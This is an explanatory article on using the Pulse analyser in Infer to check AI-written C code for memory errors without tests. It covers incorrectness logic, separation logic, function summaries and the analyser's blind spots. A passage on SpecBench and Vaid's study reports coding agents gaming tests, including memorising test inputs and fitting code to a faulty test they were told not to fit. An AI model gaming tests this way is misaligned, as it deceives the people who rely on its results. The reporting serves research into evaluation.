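# Using the Pulse static analyser to check AI-generated code without tests, and what it leaves unverified

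## What an oracle is, and why AI-written code needs one besides tests

Pulse looks for memory errors in source code by static analysis, meaning without running the code. It is part of Infer, an open-source analyser that Meta develops and uses on its own apps. According to Infer's manual, the tool needs source files and the command that builds them. It doesn't need tests, sample inputs or a description of what the program is for. It might therefore be used to help decide whether code is fit to use when nobody has good tests for it. This job has grown with AI coding agents, which are systems that write and submit software changes with little human help.

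### Oracles and tests

An oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's behaviour is acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. It formally defines an oracle as a partial function that takes a record of what someone did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. "Partial" means that the function has no answer for some records.

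A test with an expected output pairs an input with an oracle, and a test suite is a collection of such pairs. *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2024) used tests of this kind on AI-written C. One of them runs a sorting function on the array 12, 2, 4, 3 and compares the result with 2, 3, 4, 12.

Tools have generated test inputs automatically for decades. Expected results are harder to produce because someone has to know the right answer. Language models have the same difficulty. *Nexus* (2025) reports a manual analysis of every wrong test that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote from task descriptions. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, the expected output was at fault in 88.89% of the wrong tests and the input in 11.11%.

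Some oracles need no expected result. Barr and colleagues call an oracle implicit if it relies on knowledge that holds for nearly every program, such as the fact that a crash is almost always a mistake. An implicit oracle can check the sorting function without a description of what the function should do, so it will also pass a function that returns the array unsorted, provided nothing crashes. There are rare exceptions to this general knowledge, such as a tool designed to cause crashes. Pulse applies an implicit oracle to program text, whereas the oracles in the survey mostly judge runs.

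### Where tests fall short

Many AI-written changes arrive with no tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that five coding agents had submitted to Java and Python projects. Of the 4,387 that altered program code, 50.4% altered no test. A project's older tests might still catch a mistake in such a change, so the researchers reran the test suites for 1,877 merged pull requests and recorded how many of the new lines the older tests executed. They executed 61.5% of the new lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none.

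Tests covered little of the error handling in either language. Old and new tests together missed 86.0% of the added lines in Java try-catch blocks (a sample of just 43 lines) and 81.0% of those in Python (1,356 lines). The tests check even less than all these figures suggest, because a test can execute a line without comparing anything the line produces with a right answer.

Agents do not necessarily test less than people do. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, matched 1,454 agent-written pull requests with human ones from the same repositories. Contrary to their prediction, agents were less likely to leave a change without a corresponding check, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points across the four kinds of check they examined. But their instrument agreed with human labels only 4% to 60% of the time, against a target of 80%, so the comparison is weak evidence. Agents also seem to be improving.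 *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that they included tests more often over time. These findings do not help a reviewer who is looking at an untested change.

When tests exist, the model that wrote the code may have written them too, and such tests tend to repeat its mistakes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in three collections of programming problems. From the solutions that gave wrong outputs, the researchers dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the one for each task whose fault was hardest to expose. The model then wrote tests for that solution, either in the same conversation, with the faulty code in view, or in a new conversation with only the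 task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct version.

Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written independently detected 25%. Coverage did not reveal the missed faults, since for every model the tests executed more than 95% of the lines under both conditions. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains that a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and covers it, so an evaluation based on passing and coverage scores the bad test well.

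The study used small models and deliberately awkward faults, so the two percentages are a poor guide to how often a current frontier model would miss a bug. The difference between them is more reliable, because both groups of tests were run on the same faults. The researchers threw out every solution that crashed, which left only programs that run normally but return the wrong answer, and a memory analyser like Pulse can't recognise those.

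An agent can also pass tests without doing the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, each with a written specification and two test suites. The agents could run the suite that checks features one at a time. A hidden suite combined the same features and added no new requirements, so an implementation that meets the specification should pass both. Every frontier agent scored close to 100% on the visible suite, but hidden scores varied widely. At the 90th percentile, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap for programs above 25,000 lines was 100 points, meaning that the program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

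Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong for some of it. Features that work alone and fail together can be the result of ordinary bad engineering. Other cases leave less room for doubt, such as a "compiler" that consisted of a 2,900-line hash table of memorised test inputs. (Such a table could be perfectly memory-safe.)

How often agents knowingly cheat depends on the model and the wording of the instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code to fit that test. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could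 see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

### Four memory errors

C leaves the management of memory to the programmer. A program requests a block of memory with `malloc`, receives the block's address (a pointer), and returns the block with `free`. Memory safety is the property that a program only touches memory that is allocated, in bounds and still valid. Here are four common errors, beginning with the null dereference:

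```c
int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));
*p = 42;
```

When `malloc` cannot supply a block, it returns the special address `NULL`, which doesn't point to usable memory. The second line then tries to write to that address, and the program normally crashes. The fix is to check `p` before using it.

A use after free looks like this:

```c
free(p);
*p = 42;
```

When the write happens, another part of the program may own the block, so the write can corrupt unrelated data. The symptoms may appear much later and somewhere else.

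A memory leak is the opposite mistake, a block that the program never returns:

```c
void f(void) {
    int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));
}
```

When `f` ends, `p` disappears, and the program loses its only record of where the block is. A leak doesn't access forbidden memory, but *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) still treats leaks as an important class of memory bug, because a program that leaks for long enough can run out of memory and crash.

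The last fragment contains an out-of-bounds write:

```c
int a[4];
for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

C counts array elements from zero, so `a` ends at `a[3]`. The loop goes one step too far and overwrites whatever lies next to the array.

Null dereferences, uses after free and leaks are lifetime errors, though the label is a little loose for a null dereference, where no block ever existed. To find one, an analyser has to know whether a pointer leads to a live block at a given moment, which means tracking only a few states: null, allocated and freed. The out-of-bounds write is a bounds error. Its array is alive the whole time, and the analyser has to work out whether `i` can reach 4. In real programs, the answer may depend on the length of a file or on what a user typed. A tool can be good at finding lifetime errors without checking bounds at all. Infer has separate checkers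 for the two, so when Dolcetti and colleagues analysed their AI-written C, they had to switch on `pulse` for memory safety and `bufferoverrun` for array limits.

### Infer, Pulse and Pulse-X

Infer came out of academic research on program verification. Cristiano Calcagno, Dino Distefano and Peter O'Hearn founded Monoidics in 2009 to build on it. Monoidics joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, and Facebook released Infer's source code in 2015. The original engine used separation logic, a method of reasoning about small parts of memory independently, and bi-abduction, a technique for inferring what each piece of code does on its own. The engine stored these results, so it only had to re-analyse code that had changed, and it could comment on a change during review. Facebook wrote at the release that developers were fixing around 80% of the issues Infer reported.

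Le and colleagues point out that this design was odd, because Infer was based on a logic for proving that code has no bugs, but Meta used it to find bugs. A proof could fail because of a bug or a weakness in the analysis, and Infer used heuristics tuned on developers' feedback to decide whether to report the failure.

Pulse replaced Infer's old engine, which was removed in version 1.3.0, according to the release notes. Infer's *Pulse* page describes it as an "interprocedural memory safety analysis", meaning that it follows values from function to function. Pulse-X is a research version that Le and colleagues built on incorrectness logic, a logic for proving that a bug exists. They describe Pulse as its sibling, and Pulse adopted a slightly relaxed form of Pulse-X's rule for deciding which errors to report. Their paper mostly measures Pulse-X, so applying its results to Pulse requires some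 caution.

### Two ways to be wrong, and two meanings of "sound"

An oracle can err in two ways, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the miss and the false alarm. For bug-finding tools, the usual terms are false negative, a real bug the tool does not report, and false positive, a report of a bug that does not exist. Recall is the share of real bugs that a tool reports. If a program contains 40 bugs and the tool reports 30 of them, its recall is 75%, however many false positives it also reports.

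A check can raise no false alarms and still miss many errors. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, judge AI-written code by having a model write several programs for the same task and running them on the same inputs. If each input has one right output and two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A disagreement therefore always means that the model erred on that task, though it doesn't show which program is wrong. But if the programs all make the same mistake, they agree and the method misses it. On two standard benchmarks, the method detected 69% and 66% of the tasks on which a model had erred, with no false positives.

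Researchers use "sound" to mean either no false negatives or no false positives, and a reader who confuses the two will misread claims about Pulse. The notation of Barr and colleagues helps keep them separate. *D*(*a*) means that the oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, and *G*(*a*) means that *a* really is acceptable.

- *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*): whatever the oracle accepts is acceptable, so no bug of the kind it checks for gets past it. This is the traditional meaning of "sound" in static analysis, and Barr and colleagues use the word this way too. Call it sound for proving.
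- *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*): the oracle accepts everything acceptable, which is the same as saying that whatever it rejects is really at fault. Barr and colleagues call this completeness. Le and colleagues call it soundness. Call it sound for reporting.

Neither property is very useful alone, because a tool can be sound for proving by rejecting every program, or sound for reporting by never reporting anything.

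Pulse is designed to report only real bugs, with no claim that it can prove code free of them. Le and colleagues proved that false positives are impossible under the assumptions of a mathematical model, but their theorem covers Pulse-X rather than Pulse. In practice, a minority of Pulse-X's findings were false positives, all caused by code that the model did not account for. Dolcetti and colleagues describe Infer as a whole as "neither *complete* nor *sound*", meaning that it can miss real issues and report imaginary ones, which is a fair description of the tool in use.

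Someone with AI-written code and no test suite has two questions to ask about Pulse. The first is whether they can reject the code because Pulse reports an error in it, which depends on how often the reports are true and whether the reported errors could really occur when the program runs. The second is whether they can accept the code because Pulse finished and reported nothing, which depends on Pulse's recall and on what share of the possible faults in a program are memory errors.

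## The logic of proving that a bug exists

Pulse is based on incorrectness logic, which Peter O'Hearn published in 2019 as a counterpart to Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving programs correct. Both logics describe a piece of code with a triple: a condition on the state (the value of every variable) before the code runs, the code itself, and a condition on the state afterwards. The logics differ in how the final condition must match what the code can do, which determines the kind of mistake a tool makes.

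### Two triples for one program

Write post(*c*, *P*) for the set of final states that code *c* can reach from starting states that satisfy *P*.

- `{P} c {Q}` is a Hoare triple. It is true if post(*c*, *P*) ⊆ *Q*, so *Q* has to contain every final state that the code can reach, and it may contain others. *Q* is an over-approximation.
- `[P] c [Q]` is an incorrectness triple. It is true if post(*c*, *P*) ⊇ *Q*, so the code has to be able to reach every state in *Q* from some state in *P*. It may also reach states outside *Q*. *Q* is an under-approximation.

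O'Hearn calls *P* the presumption and *Q* the result. De Vries and Koutavas had studied the second inclusion in 2011 under the name "reverse Hoare logic" and used it to specify randomised algorithms. O'Hearn's main addition was a way to describe errors.

Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, compare the two logics on a very small program, which looks like this in C:

```c
if (x % 2 == 0)
    y = 42;
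```

Suppose that `y` starts at 0 and `x` can be any number. If `x` is even, the program ends with `y` at 42; otherwise, `y` stays at 0.

The Hoare triple `{y = 0} c {y = 0 or y = 42}` is true, although its postcondition also allows `x` to be 1 and `y` to be 42, a state in which no run ends. Including impossible states does no harm in a proof of correctness, because the proof still covers all the possible ones. The triple `{y = 0} c {y = 42}` is false, because a run with `x` at 3 leaves `y` at 0.

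The incorrectness triple `[y = 0] c [y = 42]` is also false, but for a different reason. The state where `x` is 1 and `y` is 42 satisfies the result, but no run starting from `y = 0` can reach it. Adding the condition that `x` is even gives a true triple, `[y = 0] c [y = 42 and x is even]`. This triple leaves out every run in which `x` is odd, which incorrectness logic allows.

If we add a line to the program that crashes when `x` is odd and `y` is 42, no run can crash. The loose Hoare postcondition still includes that state, so a tool that warned about every crash the postcondition allows would report a false positive. If the line instead crashes when `x` is odd and `y` is 0, a run with `x` at 3 does crash. But the result of the incorrectness triple contains only even values of `x`, so a tool that relied on this triple would report nothing, which is a false negative.

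### Normal and erroneous exits

Incorrectness logic labels each result with the way the code stopped. The label *ok* means that it finished normally, and *er* means that it stopped with an error. Le (2023), in *Incorrectness Logic and Underapproximation*, gives an example of each:

```
[x = 2]  x = x + 1      [ok: x = 3]
[x = 2]  assert(x > 3)  [er: x = 2]
```

The `assert` command stops the program if the condition in brackets is false. After an error the remaining lines don't run, so if the first line of a function causes an error, the whole function ends in that error.

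An *er* triple proves that a bug exists as long as at least one state satisfies its result, because the code can reach that state. It also refutes any Hoare triple that rules the state out, which Bruni and Gori's slides call the principle of denial. For example, the triple ending in `y = 42 and x is even` refutes the claim that the small program always leaves `y` at 0. Rejecting code because of a memory error uses the same reasoning to refute the claim that no run of the code ends in such an error.

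Both labels describe a state in which the program has stopped, so neither applies to a program that hangs. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* notes that neither Hoare logic nor incorrectness logic addresses termination.

### Why a proof can drop a path

Each logic has a rule of consequence, which derives new triples from old ones by changing the conditions. In Hoare logic, the precondition may become narrower and the postcondition wider. If the program works for all `x`, it works for `x = 6`, and if `y` is 0 or 42, it is less than 100.

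In incorrectness logic the directions are reversed, so the presumption may become wider and the result narrower. For example, `[y = 0] c [ok: y = 42 and x is even]` implies `[true] c [ok: y = 42 and x = 6]`, where `true` admits every starting state. The program can still reach the final state from one of the allowed starting states.

Dropping a path is one way to narrow the result. If one branch of a program leads to the states in *A* and the other to those in *B*, the full result is "*A* or *B*". An incorrectness proof can keep *A* and discard *B*, because everything in *A* remains reachable. A Hoare proof can't do this, because a postcondition of *A* alone would leave out states that the program can reach, and the proof would miss any bug among them.

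In a slide that Bruni and Gori reproduce, O'Hearn writes that in incorrectness reasoning "you get to forget some of the paths", but you must remember information as you go along a path. Correctness reasoning must cover every path, but it lets you forget information along the way. Suppose that `y` is 42 and the program runs `x = 42`. In a Hoare proof, you can summarise the outcome as `x = y` and drop the number. You can't do this in an incorrectness proof, because `x = y` also admits a state where both are 3, which the program never reaches.

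Twenty `if` statements in a row can produce more than a million paths. A tool that has to account for all of them in reasonable time will normally merge paths, and the detail this loses is a source of false positives. A tool based on incorrectness logic can instead follow a few paths exactly and ignore the rest. Ignoring paths doesn't invalidate the errors it has proved and helps keep false positives low, but the tool misses any error that occurs only on an ignored path.

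A proof can drop every path, which leaves `[P] c [er: false]`, where `false` is a condition that no state satisfies. This triple is true of every program, buggy or not, because the result contains no state for the program to reach. A Pulse run that reports no bugs establishes nothing stronger. In Hoare logic, proving a triple with `false` as the error condition would show that the code is free of such errors.

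### Describing memory piece by piece

*Incorrectness Logic for Scalable Bug Detection* (Raad, 2023) lists two limitations of the original incorrectness logic: it has to reason about the whole program state at once, and it can't target memory-safety bugs such as use after free. Raad, Josh Berdine, O'Hearn and three colleagues had addressed both in 2020 with incorrectness separation logic (ISL), which takes its description of memory from separation logic.

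Pointers make it hard to reason about a small piece of code on its own. If `x` and `y` happen to contain the same address, the line `*x = 1` also changes what `*y` returns, although it doesn't mention `y`. Separation logic deals with this through a few kinds of assertion about the heap, the memory from which `malloc` hands out blocks:

- `emp` means that the heap is empty.
- `x ↦ v` means that the heap consists of a single allocated cell, at address `x`, which contains `v`. When the content doesn't matter, one writes `x ↦ _`.
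- `P ∗ Q` means that the heap splits into two parts that don't overlap, with *P* true of one and *Q* true of the other. The symbol is the separating conjunction, and it has nothing to do with the star in `*x`.

If `x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2` is true, `x` and `y` must be different addresses, so writing to one can't affect the other. Le points out that without the separating conjunction `∗`, three pointers require three inequalities, one for each pair. Ten pointers require 45.

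The separating conjunction makes the frame rule possible. If `[P] c [ok: Q]` is true, then so is `[P ∗ R] c [ok: Q ∗ R]`, as long as the code doesn't change any variable that appears in *R*. ISL has the same rule for *er*. An analyser can therefore describe a function using only the cells the function touches, and add the rest of the heap, *R*, at each call.

Simply putting square brackets around the triples of separation logic doesn't work, however, because `free` breaks the frame rule. Separation logic describes `free(x)` as a command that starts with one cell and ends with none. As an incorrectness triple, this is

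```
[x ↦ _]  free(x)  [ok: emp]
```

which is true. Adding `x ↦ _` to both sides with the frame rule gives

```
[x ↦ _ ∗ x ↦ _]  free(x)  [ok: x ↦ _]
```

No state satisfies the new presumption, because two separate cells can't have the same address, but many states satisfy the new result. The new triple is true only if the program can reach all of those states from a state that satisfies the presumption. No such starting state exists, so the frame rule has turned a true triple into a false one. Hoare logic doesn't have this problem because a Hoare triple with an impossible precondition is automatically true.

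ISL repairs the rule by adding the assertion `x ↛`, which means that the cell at address `x` is deallocated. After `free(x)`, the cell stays in the description, marked as deallocated. Since `x ↛ ∗ x ↦ _` is impossible, adding `x ↦ _` to both sides of the triple for `free(x)` now makes both sides impossible. An incorrectness triple with an impossible result is true.

An analyser also needs this repair to report a use after free. With the triple from separation logic, a pointer to freed memory looks the same as one about which nothing is known. A proof of safety fails on either one, so the failure doesn't show whether there is a bug. `x ↛` gives the analyser positive evidence that the memory is no longer valid.

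### A use after free, line by line

ISL provides triples for the basic memory commands. The triples below follow Le's slides, except that the case where `malloc` fails comes from *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* (Lee and Nakazawa, 2025), which defines `malloc` as a choice between allocating a cell and returning null.

| Command | Presumption | Exit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
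| `x = malloc(...)`, success | `emp` | ok | `x ↦ _` |
| `x = malloc(...)`, failure | `emp` | ok | `x = null` |
| `free(x)` | `x ↦ _` | ok | `x ↛` |
| `free(x)`, already freed | `x ↛` | er | `x ↛` |
| `free(x)`, null pointer | `x = null` | er | `x = null` |
| `y = *x` (load) | `x ↦ v` | ok | `x ↦ v` and `y = v` |
| `y = *x`, after free | `x ↛` | er | `x ↛` |
| `y = *x`, null pointer | `x = null` | er | `x = null` |
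| `*x = v` (store) | `x ↦ _` | ok | `x ↦ v` |
| `*x = v`, after free | `x ↛` | er | `x ↛` |
| `*x = v`, null pointer | `x = null` | er | `x = null` |

A failed `malloc` exits with *ok*, because returning null is normal behaviour.

The row for `free(NULL)` is wrong for real C, because ISL treats the call as an error while the C standard defines it to do nothing. A proof that used this row would be valid in the logic but would produce a false positive, so an analyser for C needs triples that match C.

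Here is a function with a use after free:

```c
void f(void) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    free(x);
    *x = 1;
}
```

The proof writes down the state between the lines:

```
[emp]
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
[ok: x ↦ _]
    free(x);
[ok: x ↛]
    *x = 1;
[er: x ↛]
```

The function needs no memory from its caller, so the proof starts from `emp`. `malloc` has two triples, and the proof uses the one for successful allocation and drops the other path. The state is now `x ↦ _`, which the normal triple for `free` requires, and `free` turns it into `x ↛`. The only triple that matches a store to a deallocated address exits with *er*.

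The rule for sequences is that if one command leads from *P* to *R* with *ok*, and the next leads from *R* to *Q* with either label, the two in a row lead from *P* to *Q* with the second command's label. Applying the rule twice joins the steps into `[emp] f() [er: x ↛]`. The frame rule then extends the proof to callers that have other things in memory.

Choosing a path can also help when the program's behaviour is uncertain. Suppose `f` requested a second block, `y`, just before the last line. The allocator might reuse the address just freed from `x`, in which case the cell would count as allocated again in ISL and the store would succeed. It might equally return a fresh address. The proof follows this second case, where `x` stays deallocated and the store is still an error.

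Le uses a variant in which the function receives `x` from its caller, along with a flag `b`, and runs `free(x)` and `*x = 1` only if `b` is true. The proof takes the branch where `b` is true and arrives at

```
[b ∗ x ↦ _]  f(b, x)  [er: b ∗ x ↛]
```

The rule of consequence can widen the presumption to `x ↦ _`, which places no condition on `b`. The triple is still true, although calls with `b` false are harmless. An *er* triple means that some starting state leads to the error, but the program may have no caller that supplies that state. An analyser that has proved such a triple still has to decide whether to report it.

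The same reasoning works across functions. Le and colleagues describe a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where a function called `ssl_excert_prepend` gets a block of memory from `app_malloc` and passes it straight to `memset`, which fills the block with zeros. Pulse-X derived two *ok* triples for `app_malloc`, one that returns a valid block and one that returns null. It also had a built-in *er* triple for calling `memset` on a null pointer. Pulse-X combined this with the triple that returns null to get an *er* triple for `ssl_excert_prepend`. That triple started from `emp`, so the proof didn't depend on anything the caller did.

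### Does every bug have a proof?

ISL is sound for reporting because each of its rules produces true triples from true triples. The converse, completeness, means that every true triple has a proof. If ISL were badly incomplete, there would be real memory errors that no tool based on it could prove, however long the tool ran.

O'Hearn proved completeness for the original incorrectness logic, but the 2020 work on ISL established only soundness. Lee and Nakazawa later proved relative completeness for their version of ISL, which means that every true triple has a proof, given a perfect procedure for deciding whether one condition implies another.

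The command `skip`, which does nothing, shows why this assumption is needed. The triple `[A] skip [ok: true]` is true only if every state satisfies *A*. Proving all the true triples of this kind would therefore mean proving every true statement that *A* can express, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out if *A* can express arithmetic. Relative completeness sets this difficulty aside and concerns only whether the rules about programs are sufficient.

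For any presumption and program, Lee and Nakazawa construct a formula that describes exactly the final states the program can reach. They show that the rules of ISL can derive a triple with this formula as its result. Any other true result describes only some of those states, so the rule of consequence can derive its triple from this one.

Much of the work is handling pointers that may be equal. Suppose the presumption is `y ↦ v` and the command is `free(x)`. If `x` and `y` are the same address, the command succeeds and deallocates the cell. If they are different, there is nothing at `x` to free, and the command exits with an error. The construction splits the formula into all such cases before it handles the command.

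The theorem depends on three further choices, each of which separates it from a working analyser.

Formulas can be infinitely long because a loop might run any number of times, and the exact formula has to list the outcome for each number. Only loops require this, and finite formulas are enough if the number of iterations is limited. Lee and Nakazawa acknowledge that infinite formulas may not suit a practical automatic prover.

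Conditions can't contain arithmetic. They can express that two variables are equal or that a pointer is null, but not that `i` is less than 4. Lee and Nakazawa left arithmetic out for simplicity and argue that their case analysis would still work for finite formulas if arithmetic were added.

The original ISL recognises an address as invalid only if it is null or deallocated. Lee and Nakazawa's rules also count an address that the program never allocated. This makes `[emp] free(x) [er: emp]` true, because there is no cell to free. The frame rule would then allow `x ↦ 1` to be added to both sides, producing the false claim that freeing an allocated cell fails, so they restrict the rule to normal exits.

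### Missed bugs: the logic or the search?

If a sequential program contains a use after free that doesn't depend on arithmetic, Lee and Nakazawa's theorem guarantees that a proof of the bug exists, so a tool that misses the bug has failed to find the proof. Real code mixes pointers with arithmetic, and neither completeness theorem covers the combination, since O'Hearn's includes arithmetic but no heap. Still, neither result suggests that bugs involving both are generally unprovable. When a tool misses a lifetime error, a failed search is a more likely cause than the lack of a proof.

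Incorrectness logic can prove bugs in loops that the search may miss. Suppose a loop starts with `x` at 0 and adds 1 on each pass, and the program crashes if `x` is a million when the loop ends. One way to prove the bug is to follow the loop for a million passes, but the logic also has a shortcut called the backwards variant rule. The rule requires a condition for each number of passes, and every state that satisfies one condition must be reachable in one pass from some state that satisfies the previous condition. Here the condition for *n* passes is `x = n`, so the rule directly proves that `x` can be 1000000 when the loop ends.

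But coming up with the series is much harder for a complicated loop. Takhar and Roy report in *Incorrectness Proofs with Underapproximation Invariants* that this rule has remained hard to automate, and that tools based on incorrectness logic instead follow loops for a limited number of passes. They find that this works well for shallow bugs, but that deep ones remain difficult to find.

The logic itself leaves out other bugs. The original ISL had no way to treat a memory leak as an error, so Le and colleagues extended it for Pulse-X. The original ISL also covers only sequential programs. *Concurrent incorrectness separation logic*, by Raad, Berdine and colleagues, develops a separate version for errors that arise when parts of a program run at the same time, such as data races and deadlocks. The logic can prove that an answer is wrong only if someone has written an assertion about it, for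 example that the array a sorting function returns should be sorted.

The search can also introduce false positives if it departs from the rules. A path counts as evidence only if its conditions can all be true together. Pulse-X checks this with a solver that Le's slides describe as incomplete, and "dumb but fast" rather than smart but slow. If the solver misses a contradiction, the tool may report an error on a path that no run can take.

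More computing time would reduce the number of missed bugs, but a clean run would still not prove that there are none. A tool that tried ever longer executions on ever more inputs would eventually find any memory error that the program can reach. On a program with no errors, it would run forever and could never rule out an error in an execution it had not yet tried. An analyser that comments on code during review has only minutes to run, so it has to stop searching at some point.

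## How Pulse turns code into function summaries, and where the search stops

Pulse saves time by analysing each function on its own and storing the result as a summary. A summary is a list of before-and-after descriptions, and Pulse reuses it wherever other code calls the function. Le and colleagues published the full algorithm for Pulse-X, where each description is an ISL triple. Pulse works in broadly the same way.

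### From source code to a summary

Infer works in two phases. During capture, it intercepts the project's build and translates each file the compiler processes into a simpler intermediate language. During analysis, it works only on this translation.

The translation turns an `if` statement into a choice between two paths, one that starts by assuming the condition is true and one that starts by assuming it is false. A `while` loop becomes any number of passes that each assume the loop's condition is true, followed by an exit that assumes it is false. The analyser abandons a path when it finds that its assumptions contradict each other.

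Pulse then executes the function symbolically, using symbols in place of actual inputs. For each path, it keeps one description of memory and the conditions assumed so far. Each description is called a disjunct because the program may be in one described state or another.

Le and colleagues illustrate the process with two functions, which look like this in C:

```c
void set(int **y, int v) {
    int *z = *y;
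    *z = v;
}

void foo(void) {
    int **x = malloc(sizeof(int *));
    if (x == NULL) return;
    *x = NULL;
    set(x, 1);
}
```

`foo` allocates a cell, stores null in it and passes the cell's address to `set`. `set` reads the null and tries to write through it, so the program crashes.

When the analysis of `foo` reaches the call, it needs a summary of `set`. According to *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025), Infer first looks in a database of finished summaries. If the summary isn't there but the code of `set` is available, Infer pauses the analysis of `foo`, analyses `set`, stores the result and then resumes `foo`.

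The analysis of `set` starts with no information about memory. The function's first line reads `*y`, and the ISL triple for a successful read requires a cell at `y`. Because that cell is missing from its description of memory, Pulse-X uses a technique called biabduction to infer what memory the caller must have supplied.

Biabduction compares the current state with the state that the next command requires. It looks for a missing part, which the caller must have provided, and a frame, which the command leaves alone, so that

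```
required ∗ frame  ⇒  current ∗ missing
```

The implication goes in this direction because an incorrectness proof may narrow a result but not widen it. Infer's old engine, which was designed to prove code safe, used the opposite direction.

On the first line of `set`, the read requires `y ↦ w`. The current state contains no heap memory, so `y ↦ w` is the missing part, and the analyser adds it to the presumption of `set`. On the second line, `z` contains the address `w`, so a successful write requires `w ↦ _`. The current state is `y ↦ w`, so the missing part is `w ↦ _` and the frame is `y ↦ w`.

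Either line can also fail, because the pointer is null or because it leads to freed memory. The analyser follows each of these cases as a separate path. The finished summary of `set` has five entries (Le and colleagues call each entry a summary):

| Entry | Presumption | Exit | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `y ↦ w` and `w = null` | er | `y ↦ w` and `w = null` | The write fails on a null pointer |
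| 2 | `y = null` | er | `y = null` | The read fails on a null pointer |
| 3 | `y ↛` | er | `y ↛` | The read fails on freed memory |
| 4 | `y ↦ w ∗ w ↦ _` | ok | `y ↦ w ∗ w ↦ v` | Both lines succeed |
| 5 | `y ↦ w ∗ w ↛` | er | `y ↦ w ∗ w ↛` | The write fails on freed memory |

In `foo`, the state just before the call is `x ↦ null`, and only entry 1 matches it. Entries 2 and 3 need `x` to be null or freed, but `x` points to a live cell. Entries 4 and 5 need that cell to contain the address of another cell, but it contains null. The analyser therefore applies entry 1 and concludes that `foo` ends in an error. The resulting triple for `foo` has the presumption `emp`, so the crash does not depend on any memory supplied by `foo`'s caller.

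A function that only passed its own parameter on to `set` would not rule out any of the other entries. All five would apply, and biabduction would add their requirements to that function's presumption. A condition for an error can therefore pass up through several calls until some caller satisfies it.

This design lets Pulse analyse code that has no `main` function. It also means that an entry missing from one summary is missing at every call that uses it.

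### Code that never reaches the analyser

Code can be left out of the analysis as early as the capture stage. If a missing header stops a file from compiling, Infer may translate only some of the project, or none of it, and still finish without an error.

In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three releases of Infer on 20,000 snapshots of open-source C and C++ projects, half with a known vulnerability and half with the fix. With version 1.3.0, released in May 2026, only 786 snapshots succeeded at the first attempt without a warning that the capture was partial. Another 13,444 counted as successes after a partial capture. Infer captured nothing at first from a further 4,120, which counted as successes after a recovery procedure that didn't guarantee Infer had analysed the source code.

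In one case, Infer 1.1.0 finished successfully on a vulnerable version of the emulator QEMU and reported no issues, but the original log recorded zero source files and functions. In another case, version 1.3.0 captured 16 files and 253 functions of the Linux kernel, but there was no evidence that these included the file changed by the fix.

These figures overstate the problem for a developer whose project already builds. Tang and colleagues used snapshots up to ten years old, often without the required libraries and submodules, and set Infer to continue after failures. But the cases show that a successful exit is poor evidence that the analysis covered the code. Anyone checking a change with Pulse should at least confirm that Infer captured the changed files.

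### Loops

Infer's old engine handled loops by looking for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true however often the loop runs. Pulse-X only has to find one execution that fails, so it unrolls each loop a limited number of times. It handles recursive functions similarly.

Pulse also has a limit, which Infer's manual lists as `--pulse-widen-threshold`. Vanegue and colleagues give the default as 3. The following function contains a use after free that occurs on every run in which `malloc` succeeds:

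```c
void late(void) {
    int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));
    if (p == NULL) return;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < 10)
        i++;
    free(p);
    *p = 1;
}
```

After three passes, `i` is 3, but the loop exits only when `i` is at least 10. No explored path reaches the last two lines, so under this rule Pulse would miss the error. It would also miss an error after any other loop with a fixed count well above the limit, such as one that clears a ten-element array, unless the loop can exit early.

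If the loop ran until `i` reached a parameter `n`, Pulse could exit the loop after zero to three passes by assuming a suitable value of `n`, and would then reach the use after free. A loop with an unspecified number of passes can therefore be easier for Pulse to analyse than one with a large fixed number.

Many bugs in code with loops can occur after only a few iterations. Pulse-X found a nearly three-year-old memory leak in `www_body`, a 426-line OpenSSL function with several loops. The leak occurred when one allocation failed, so a path with few loop iterations could be enough to reveal it.

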